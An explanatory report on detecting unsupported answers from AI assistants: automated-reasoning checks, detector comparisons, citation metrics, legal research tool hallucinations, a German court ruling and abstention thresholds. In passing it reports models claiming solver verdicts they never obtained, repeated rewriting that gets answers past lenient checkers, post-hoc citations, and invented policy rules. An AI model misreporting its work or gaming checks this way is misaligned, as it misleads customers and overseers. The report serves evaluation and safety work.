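Soundness equals 1 − *bm*, where *b* is the share of answers that are unsupported and *m* is the share of those that the checker approves. A checker that approves nothing therefore has a soundness of 100%. Soundness also rises when unsupported answers are rarer, even if the checker is no better. In this test, a third of the decisions concerned unsupported answers. If only 1% of an assistant's answers were unsupported, a checker that approved everything would score 99%, which is the researchers' target.

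An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining can raise a system's score on this measure, and they also report the share of correct answers approved. They prefer soundness to precision because the companies using ARc want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. That is reasonable for a company estimating its total number of incidents, but the share of approvals that are wrong matters more to a customer, who sees only the approved answers. This share also depends on how many answers are unsupported. If 5% were, about 1 approval in 160 would be wrong at the same miss and false-alarm rates.

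AWS's marketing is harder to reconcile with these results. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. Neither announcement defines this measure or describes a test of it. In the researchers' test, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its overall accuracy was 42.4%.

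The miss rate is uncertain because the three runs on each answer aren't independent. The ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four answers. Counting each of the 186 unsupported answers once gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 5%.

### Other methods on the same answers

An and colleagues ran the same test on other detectors. The next table converts their results to miss and false-alarm rates. An answer counts as flagged if the method did not approve it.

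| Method | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINC, another logic-based system | 0.2% | 93.4% | 99.9% |
| ARc, all three translations agree | 1.8% | 85.1% | 99.4% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 2.5% | 83.1% | 99.2% |
| ARc, one translation | 4.8% | 72.0% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 5.4% | 67.6% | 98.2% |
| One Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge | 6.3% | 64.6% | 97.9% |
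| The same judge with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 45.0% | 97.1% |
| FACTS Grounding, span-level | 15.2% | 29.4% | 95.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 21.1% | 13.7% | 93.0% |
| RefChecker | 24.6% | 24.0% | 91.9% |
| Proof of Thought, another logic-based system | 33.9% | 27.8% | 88.8% |
| MiniCheck | 34.9% | 15.6% | 88.5% |
| FACTS Grounding, response-level | 49.1% | 12.4% | 83.8% |

SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers a model generates to the same question. RefChecker uses one model to extract claims and another to check them. MiniCheck, covered earlier, compares one sentence with one document. FACTS Grounding is a set of instructions for language-model judges, and the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. In its response-level version, the judge gives one verdict on the whole answer.

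Only ARc and LINC reached 99% soundness, and LINC failed to process 696 of the 1,689 cases. The methods rank very differently by balanced accuracy. SelfCheckGPT scored 83%, while ARc scored 57%, only slightly above chance.

Most of ARc's lead over the single judge in soundness comes from approving fewer answers. The judge made 400 correct approvals and 35 wrong ones. Discarding 58% of these approvals at random would leave about 169 correct ones, the same number as ARc, and about 15 wrong ones, compared with ARc's 10. The judge's soundness would then be 99.1%, which meets the target. ARc's approvals are somewhat more reliable than the judge's, but the difference is far smaller than the gap between 1.8% and 6.3% suggests.

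The miss rate depended heavily on the judge's instructions. With the same Claude model, it was 6.3% under AWS's own instructions and 49.1% under the response-level FACTS instructions. AWS instructs the judge to look for conditions, exceptions and edge cases that the answer omits. A company can easily add a similar instruction to its own judge, but it should expect more false alarms.

ARc is strict partly because it requires three translations to agree. Compared with a single translation, this cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Using logic isn't enough to make a check strict, since Proof of Thought also uses it and has a miss rate of 33.9%.

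### Errors made by altering correct answers

The researchers produced nearly all the unsupported answers by altering correct ones. They made 112 that contradict the document, for example by changing "yes" to "no" while keeping the conditions. They made 56 by deleting a condition, and four by merging contradictory answers. The other 14 belong to questions that the original annotators had marked as unanswerable from the document.

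An and colleagues caution that these alterations may not represent the errors language models make in practice. The concern is serious because Chen and colleagues' trained detector did far worse on natural errors than on manufactured ones. None of the alterations adds a plausible new rule, such as a restocking fee. The 1.8% miss rate therefore mainly describes how well ARc catches contradictions and missing conditions, and is weak evidence of how well it would catch fabrications like Cursor's.

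The scoring was also stricter than AWS's advice to its customers. The test counted "untranslatable" answers as stopped, but a company that follows the integration guide may send them, so its miss rate could be higher than the published one.

### Deferring and rewriting

An and colleagues argue that an unapproved answer is a deferral rather than a failure, because the assistant can rewrite it or pass the customer to a person. Their example of a harmful approval is telling a customer that she qualifies for 0% interest. A lender may well find it worthwhile to withhold several good answers to avoid that one, but a shop would gain little from an assistant that handed 85% of its correct answers about refunds to staff.

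Rewriting can reduce the number of deferrals. The researchers collected customer-facing policies from six businesses, had people vet the rules, and let a language model revise rejected answers using the solver's feedback. The share of answers judged valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Within five rounds, revision fixed 83.3% of the answers that were initially invalid and 68.8% of those initially satisfiable, but only 24.6% of the ambiguous ones. Ambiguous answers often require a change to the rules instead, because two variables overlap in meaning.

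More than half of the answers were still not approved after three rounds. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so checking alone would take 20 to 60 seconds for an answer that needs three rewrites.

ARc itself judged which rewritten answers were valid, so the rise to 46% doesn't establish that they were right. In a separate experiment on the ConditionalQA questions, other detectors also reviewed the results. ARc's approvals rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after up to ten rounds. The published figures imply that a group of three language-model judges rejected about 43% of the answers ARc finally approved. This is weak evidence against ARc, because a similar group wrongly rejected two thirds of the supported answers in the main test, but it shows how often the methods disagree.

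The 14 unanswerable questions are a better test, because no rewrite should pass. ARc approved one of the final answers, the group of judges approved nine, and the FACTS instructions and a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge approved all 14. Repeated rewriting gives the model several chances to get past the checker, so a lenient checker can eventually approve an answer to a question that the policy doesn't settle.

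### Ryanair's refund policy

The researchers also used Ryanair's refund policy to measure how much human vetting helps. They wrote 62 test cases based on sentences in the policy, questions from a language model and questions from three people.

| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers approved | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Supported answers approved | 11 of 44 | 20 of 44 |

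Vetting nearly doubled the number of correct approvals and removed both wrong ones. The paper reports a miss rate of 8.7% before vetting, but its counts give 2 of 18, or 11.1%. Because the test included so few unsupported answers, the true miss rate after vetting could be as high as about 18%. The researchers also used some of the test cases while correcting the rules and held back only about a third of the cases, so performance on new questions may be worse.

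The work took several hours and revealed problems in the policy. Passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this applies only to those who didn't travel. It is also unclear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. Only the airline can resolve these points, and any assistant answering from the same text would have to guess.

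Exceptions caused a different kind of error. Early in the policy, Ryanair states that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The software turned the general statement into an absolute rule, which conflicted with the rule about denied boarding. Given a correct answer that such a passenger could have a refund, the software returned the verdict "impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules. A language-model judge might have handled the exception correctly, but it would not necessarily have shown the airline the conflict, which would affect every similar answer.

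AWS now automates some of these repairs. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one process that changes the rules until they pass the company's tests and another that rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguous translations. The first process should save time, but it makes the tests more important, since the software may change a correct rule to satisfy an incorrect test.

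### Answers that are logically true but misleading

An answer can be logically proven and still be misleading. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, point out that people routinely infer more from a sentence than logic allows. If tariffs for France will rise by 10%, it follows logically that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will rise. But a reader would infer that other countries might be affected, for which there is no evidence.

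Conditions create the same problem in customer service. The shop lets customers exchange sale items and doesn't mention receipts for exchanges, so "If you have the receipt, you can exchange a sale item" follows from the rules. But a customer without a receipt would reasonably conclude that she can't exchange hers. Rewriting could make such answers more common, because a model can often turn a "satisfiable" answer into a valid one by adding conditions, and the solver doesn't penalise unnecessary conditions.

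Chan and colleagues propose that a language model list what a reader would infer from each statement, so that the solver can check those inferences too. They haven't tested the idea, and they acknowledge that the model could invent irrelevant inferences. They reject showing users the proof instead, because many wouldn't read it or notice the problem.

Their examples are constructed, so they don't show how often real assistants produce such statements. The objection is a good reason not to equate a valid verdict with a helpful answer. It justifies preferring a language-model judge only if that judge detects misleading implications more reliably.

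Strict logic can also reject conclusions that people rightly accept. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 examples from a dataset of confidentiality agreements, marking a conclusion as supported or contradicted only if the text established this without unstated assumptions. As a result, 89 conclusions that the original annotators had labelled supported or contradicted became neutral. A company that uses a solver will get similar false alarms unless it writes down the assumptions its staff take for granted.

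In the same experiment, the strictness reduced one kind of error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly treated a neutral conclusion as supported in 20.3% of all examples when it classified the contracts directly, but in 3.9% when it translated them into logic and a solver gave the verdict. However, the models often added assumptions to the translation that were not in the contract. Some also reported a verdict as if they had run the solver, but actually running it gave a different result.

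### Errors in the translation

*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues that a solver should make the final decision, because even strong learned judges wrongly accept more than 1% of violations, whereas a solver guarantees that every accepted result satisfies the formal rules. ARc uses a solver and still had a miss rate of 1.8%. If the test labels are right, those errors must have come from translating the policy or the answers into logic, which the solver's guarantee doesn't cover. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks an assistant's actions instead of its answers, has the same limit because its guarantees depend on the formal policy and trusted inputs.

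A wrong translation can be hard to notice because it may give the expected verdict. Suppose the shop allows refunds up to and including day 30, but the model translates the rule as "fewer than 30 days". Every test with a ten-day-old purchase will still pass. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) collected 950 translations by language models, 260 of which gave the right verdict but didn't match the reference formula. A model trained to recognise such errors ranked a random correct translation above a random faulty one 96% of the time, compared with 86% for a method based on agreement among five attempts. ARc also relies on agreement, though among different models, and three models can make the same mistake. The test used general logic problems, so the rates may differ for company policies.

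Translation into logic remains difficult, especially for small models. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on translations by Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a benchmark of logic problems, the model's first attempt matched the correct formula 44% of the time, up from 16% before training. If translations fail this often, requiring several to agree will reject many good answers.

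Logic works better when the model has less to translate. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, use logic to make decisions rather than check them. Claude Opus 4.7 first turns the policy into a logic program. For each question, a smaller model extracts only the facts, such as the number and weight of a passenger's bags, and a solver calculates the result.

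| Accuracy | Policy given to the model as text | Logic program |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees, three larger models | 1% to 38% | 94% to 100% |
| Airline baggage fees, smallest model | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax, all four models | 0% to 10% | 31% |
| Workplace conduct, all four models | 95% to 96% | 93% to 97% |

The gain on baggage fees is very large, but the comparison disadvantaged the models that received the policy as text. None was a leading model in 2026, and their replies averaged about 65 tokens, leaving little room for written arithmetic. On income tax, all four models scored exactly 31% with the logic program, which suggests the shared program was missing rules. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translated policies.

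The workplace rules were simple but required judgement, so the solver added almost nothing. A shop that refuses refunds on items with "excessive wear" would have the same problem, because a language model or an employee would have to decide what counts as excessive before the solver could apply the rule.

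## Checking whether citations support the answer

Turning a policy into logic takes hours of staff time, and staff have to revisit the rules whenever the policy changes. Making the assistant cite a source for each claim takes less work, and it lets software, staff or the customer check the claim against the source. Since 2023, two large legal publishers have sold research tools that search legal documents and link their answers to what they find. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools and found false statements or misused sources in 17% to 33% of the responses.

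### Four questions about a citation

The table uses the invented shop, which allows refunds within 30 days with a receipt and only exchanges for sale items.

| Question | How to answer it | A citation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited document exist? | Lookup | A link to a returns guide the shop never wrote |
| Is it the current version? | Lookup | A link to the old page, which allowed 60 days |
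| Does the cited passage support the claim? | Entailment judgement | "We deduct a 10% restocking fee", with a link to the refund policy |
| Did the model use the passage? | Experiment | The model remembers "30 days" from its training and then finds a page that matches |

Software can do both lookups quickly and almost without error if the company keeps a dated list of its pages. Judging whether a passage supports a claim takes a person, an entailment classifier or a language-model judge, each of which makes mistakes. Reading the answer next to its source can't settle the last question, which is about how the model produced the answer.

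### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

| Claim | Sentence cited | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| You can get a refund within 30 days if you have the receipt | First | Yes |
| You can exchange a sale item | First | No |
| | Second | Yes |
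| We deduct a 10% restocking fee | First | No |

Two of the four citations support their claims, so citation precision is 50%. Two of the three claims have full support, so citation recall is 67%.

Precision is easy to improve without making the reply more faithful. If the assistant deleted the two bad citations, precision would rise to 100%, but the customer would still read about a restocking fee that doesn't exist. Recall would stay at 67% until the assistant removed the claim about the fee.

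Some researchers define recall differently. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing AI research tools, measures "citation thoroughness", which is the number of accurate citations in an answer divided by the number it could have included. Its worked example has seven citations, four of them accurate, and ten possible accurate ones, so precision is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. The shop's reply would get 100% for thoroughness, because only two accurate citations are possible and it includes both. The invented fee doesn't lower the score, because no source supports it and it therefore adds no possible accurate citations. A company that wants to catch policy fabrications should therefore measure recall over claims.

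A source may also support only part of a claim. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each pair of claim and source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. A score of 0 fits the claim "you can get a refund within 30 days" if the policy also requires a receipt. But because the method checks each source separately, a faithful claim that included both conditions could get two scores of 0 if it cited one page for the time limit and another for the receipt requirement.

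### Three legal research tools, tested in 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two products from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research searches court decisions, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practice guides written by the company's lawyers.

The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that they couldn't pick ones they already knew the tools would get wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 were about recent changes in the law or differences between courts, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

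People with legal expertise scored every response by hand. The researchers rejected letting AI tools check themselves because the distinctions depend on which authority governs. Another labeller, using only the written criteria, rescored 48 responses and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them (kappa = 0.77).

| Label | Meaning | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Correct, with valid citations for the key claims | Accurate |
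| Misgrounded | Correct, but a cited source doesn't support the claim or doesn't apply | Hallucinated |
| Ungrounded | Correct, but without citations for key claims | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | Contains a false statement | Hallucinated |
| Refusal | Doesn't answer, or gives irrelevant information | Incomplete |

For example, a response saying that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, but it is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

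The last column of the next table is calculated from the others and leaves out the incomplete responses.

| Product | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 22 March to 22 April | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 23 to 27 May | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 22 March to 22 April | About 20% | 62% | 17% | About 46% |

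Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly because it often failed to give a complete answer. With 202 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4, answering without search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

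Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave Westlaw more opportunities for error. Under the scoring rules in the study's preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), one false statement made the whole response incorrect, even if it was immaterial. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's with the same error rate per word, roughly 31% of them would have contained an error. Length therefore seems to explain less than half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 44%.

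The researchers judged citations only in correct answers, so the study doesn't give citation precision or recall for any of the tools. Its hallucination rate also covers more than unsupported claims. A response that accurately repeats an overruled decision counts as hallucinated, although it is faithful to its source. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard, and they say the rates don't estimate how often lawyers see such errors in practice. The rates are even less useful for estimating errors at a shop with one page of rules, but several of the errors could easily occur there.

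### Errors behind working links

Lexis+ AI's links led to real documents, but those documents did not always support its answers. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, the tool cited a real 2010 case in which another judge wrote the opinion.

Checking that the cited document is current can still miss an outdated rule in the answer. In an answer about vehicle searches, Lexis+ AI described the rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, which overturned *Arturo D.* A lookup would have confirmed that *Lopez* was still in force, although the rule in the answer was not. The shop could have the same problem if its current page mentioned that customers used to have 60 days, and the assistant offered 60 days with a link to that page.

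Other answers attributed a statement to the wrong speaker. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. A detector that relies on matching words could easily accept that answer. A customer-service assistant could make a similar mistake with the sentence "Customers often ask whether we deduct a 10% restocking fee" on a shop's website, by treating the customers' question as the shop's policy.

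Ask Practical Law AI made an error that is especially relevant to company policies, because they often state a rule and then an exception. Asked whether people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern US states, it answered yes. The article it cited stated the federal ban on possession, then explained that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had held the ban unconstitutional. Someone who checked the answer against only the statement of the ban might well have approved it. A citation check should therefore cover enough of the document to include the exceptions, even though long inputs make many detectors less accurate.

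Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of each hallucination, and some had more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool often found apparently relevant documents and misread them. The bank's support agent had a similar problem, since it barely improved when researchers gave it the right passages.

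### The vendors' replies

LexisNexis told LawNext, in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), that Lexis+ AI "delivers hallucination-free linked legal citations". Jeffrey Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer, said "linked" meant that a user could open the source, and that a citation without a link was one the company had not been able to validate. He also said the company's own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate than the Stanford study, and that an upgrade in late April 2024, after the study's tests, addressed many of the problems.

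A Thomson Reuters executive had said that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". LawNext reprints the full remark, in which he added that the company did not often see a made-up case name or statute. Both companies were mainly talking about whether the cited document exists, while the researchers also asked whether it supports the answer. The companies' claims could therefore be true in their narrow sense and still mislead a lawyer who thought "hallucination-free" applied to the answer itself.

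Thomson Reuters also objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which the company said was not intended for researching statutes and court decisions. The researchers replied that they had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool without success. The company then gave them access, and they found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also gave about twice as many accurate answers.

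The published rates are now old. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* was still citing 17% to 33% for legal research systems that use RAG. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* recommends caution because the study covered older versions. It also cites *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. That case is a reason not to assume that newer tools have solved the problem, but a single brief can't establish an error rate.

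### Citations attached afterwards

Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the answer and left out any case Westlaw had red-flagged as no longer good law. If so, the check for outdated sources removed the citation but left the outdated rule in the answer, and users had no link to follow for the claims most likely to be wrong. Removing such a citation can raise citation precision, but a company that also measures citation recall would see the problem, because the claim would have no support. It is safer to remove or rewrite the claim along with the citation.

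A citation added later can also be accurate without having influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls such citations "post-rationalized". Its example is a model that already knows the capital of Germany and then looks for a document that agrees. It may cite a page that states the fact, or one that merely contains the city's name. The first page supports the answer and the second doesn't, but the model used neither to produce it. The paper defines a citation as faithful only if the answer causally depends on the document, and conjectures that testing this requires information about how the model generated the citation. (This is a different meaning of "faithful" from the one used for policy answers, which requires only that the source support them.)

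Once the shop changes its policy, it matters whether the model remembered the 30 days or read them on the page. To find out, the shop could change the limit to 45 days in a test copy of the page and ask again. A model that relies on the page will change its answer, while one that relies on memory may still answer "30 days" and look for an old page to cite. The test is too slow to run on every reply, but a company could run it on its most important rules before launch.

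In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared models that cite while writing with systems that add or verify citations after a draft. Citing afterwards covered more of the answer, with competitive accuracy and moderate delay, while citing during writing was more precise but slower. Search quality mattered most for both. They recommend adding citations afterwards in most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision is critical, as in strict claim verification.

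A policy assistant is probably one of the precision-critical cases. If the second step has to find a source for every sentence, it may attach the refund policy to the invented restocking fee because that is the closest page. The link would make the fee look better supported. A company that adds citations after the answer is written should let the software report that it found no source, and treat that as a reason to withhold the claim.

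### Citation counts and automatic checkers

Counting citations is a poor substitute for checking them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on questions about the news. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate (97.8%) but came fifth in accuracy (85.0%). Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate (84.7%) but came third in accuracy (93.7%). Across all six, the rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. But with only six chatbots, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship.

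Citations can also be missing where users most need them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, for 3,481 medical questions. Of these summaries, 327 (9.4%) cited no sources, while the rest cited 8.5 on average. Longer, more complex and riskier questions were less likely to get a summary with citations. If a policy assistant behaved the same way, a checker that examined only citations would skip many of the riskiest answers.

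Automatic checkers can do much of the comparison. In the audit of AI search tools described earlier, GPT-5.2 agreed with one human annotator more often than the legal labellers agreed with each other, and it agreed with the other annotator slightly less often than that. But the legal labellers used three labels and worked on harder material, so this doesn't mean that a language model can check legal citations as well as the legal labellers can.

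### The Munich ruling

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich considered Google AI Overviews whose central claim did not appear in the sources they cited (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies had found that Google's autocomplete suggested a search for the parent company's shop and the German word for "scam", and that the resulting overview began with "yes". The overview linked the publishers to another business and accused them of luring customers into subscriptions.

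None of the linked pages made that connection. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about someone else and didn't mention the publishers. The court concluded that the overview was Google's own statement and issued a preliminary injunction against most of the claims the publishers had challenged.

Google argued that users could follow the links to check the summary and that they knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. It applied the rule that German courts use for people who read only a newspaper's front page. The overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users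 had to read every linked page.

The court also found that Google could have checked the overview itself, at least by comparing its statements with its source pages. The court left open whether this duty begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google still had not made the comparison. Google plans to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

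This was probably mistaken identity, as in a later case from Aachen. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that Google's AI Mode attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and that the Aachen court also issued an injunction.

In the Munich case, Google could have caught the problem with its first-listed source by searching the page for the publishers' names, without judging entailment. A shop could check amounts and deadlines the same way. A simple search would flag the invented restocking fee, because "10%" appears nowhere in the refund policy. But a 30-day limit on exchanges would pass, because the policy contains "30 days". The search would probably not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot either, because the page the chatbot linked was about bereavement travel, even though it contradicted the answer.

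## Declining to answer when the policy is silent

A citation check can show that no page supports an answer, but it can't supply the missing rule. The invented shop's policy doesn't mention fees, so if a customer asks whether the shop deducts a restocking fee, the assistant should abstain, either by telling her that the policy doesn't say or by passing her to a member of staff. Models often answer anyway. In tests that gave them passages without the answer, they declined to answer between about 2% and 90% of the questions, depending on the model and the test.

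### Why models guess

When a shop's policy doesn't mention a restocking fee, a model can easily invent one. Many shops charge this fee, so it appears in many policies in the model's training data. The search will also have returned a page about refunds at the right shop, and a made-up 10% fee fits with both that page and the training data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such guesses to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to produce likely text. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't tell the true date from the many plausible false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least 20% of birthdays. A model has much the same difficulty with a small shop's refund rules.

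Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Of ten popular tests the researchers reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses. Adding search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

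Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in a test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The deduction is 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds the target. The paper doesn't measure how much of models' guessing comes from the scoring. Still, a company that compares assistants by accuracy alone will also be rewarding guesses, on a small scale.

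### When an answer is worth the risk

A company can set the target from its own costs. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *E* the cost of a wrong answer and *H* the cost of handing the customer to a person. Answering costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average, and a handoff costs *H*. The assistant should therefore answer only if (1 − *p*)*E* is less than *H*, which means:

*p* > 1 − *H*/*E*

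If a handoff costs $5 and an error costs $200, the threshold is 1 − 5/200, or 97.5%. In the scoring Kalai and colleagues propose, that threshold corresponds to deducting 39 points for each wrong answer.

The confidence threshold for answering depends heavily on the subject, so a single threshold will be too strict for some questions and too lax for others. If an error about a cheap item costs $20, the assistant needs to be only 75% sure, but if an error about an air fare costs $800, it needs to be 99.4% sure.

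The formula also assumes that staff always give the right answer. If they are wrong at a rate *s*, a handoff costs *H* + *sE*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *s* − *H*/*E*. With a staff error rate of 2%, the threshold would be 95.5% instead of 97.5%.

### What overconfidence costs

This rule works only if the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers with a stated confidence of 98%, but only 94% are right. The assistant sends them all because 98% is above the threshold. The 60 errors cost $12,000, whereas handing over all 1,000 customers would have cost $5,000. If the 98% had been accurate, there would have been 20 errors costing $4,000, and sending the answers would have been cheaper.

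The usual measure of this problem is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size. The result can be small even when there is a gap where it matters. Suppose an assistant gives 900 answers at 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time, and gives 100 at 98% confidence and is right 94% of the time. Its calibration error is only 0.4 percentage points, but the company loses money on those 100 answers on average.

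An assistant can be perfectly calibrated and still give the company no way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This happens if it states 95% confidence for every answer and is right 95% of the time. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

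Checking calibration near such a high threshold takes many labelled answers. If staff review 100 answers given at 98% confidence and find two errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate still runs from about 0.6% to 7%.

### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model for one. *Know2Guess* (2026), a test of what models know, includes a prompt for a decision to answer or abstain, a confidence from 0 to 100, the answer and a short reason code. This works with any model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the reply, so it can be wrong too. A model that has seen many restocking fees may state 98% confidence in one it invented.

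As it writes, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software can combine the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a score. This score measures how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the shop has the rule described. "A 10% restocking fee" is a stock phrase, so it can score highly even if the shop charges no such fee. A correct answer can score poorly when the probability is split among several equally good phrasings.

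Another approach is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, as SelfCheckGPT does. Semantic entropy first groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "bring your receipt" and "you'll need the receipt" count as one. If *q* is the share of samples in a group, the entropy is the sum of −*q* log₂ *q* over all groups. Suppose five of ten samples say there is no restocking fee, three put it at 10% and two at 15%. The entropy is then about 1.49 bits, a sign that the model is guessing, whereas it would be zero if all ten agreed.

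A fabrication that appears in every sample passes this test, because the test measures only how much the answers vary. All the samples come from the same model and usually from the same passages, so whatever leads the model to invent a rule once may do so every time. Several Cursor customers, for instance, received the same one-device rule. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates, which this test would have caught. But when they asked it how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so the most common answer would have been wrong however many samples they took.

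The last signal is whether the retrieved passages contain enough information for a definite answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Google researchers, used a separate model to judge this. Unlike an entailment check, which compares a finished answer with the source, this check can run before the assistant writes anything. Passages can be on the right subject and still be insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas.

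Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. The published figures imply that it accepted 4 of the 53 insufficient sets of passages, or about 8%. Like any check limited to retrieved passages, it can also treat the policy as silent when retrieval missed the relevant page, and it will accept an outdated page.

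Joren and colleagues also used a simple statistical formula to combine this judgement with the model's own confidence. At the strictest settings, the combination raised one model's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10 percentage points on one dataset, compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference for the same model on a harder dataset.

### Choosing how many questions to answer

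A company can use any of these signals to rank the assistant's answers by confidence and send only the most confident ones. Plotting the error rate among sent answers against the share of questions answered shows the trade-off between the two. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 questions, assuming each handoff costs $5 and each error costs $200.

| Share answered | Errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
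|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 8.0% | $16,000 |
| 90% | 36 | 4.0% | $7,700 |
| 70% | 10 | 1.4% | $3,500 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.8% | $3,300 |
| 30% | 2 | 0.7% | $3,900 |

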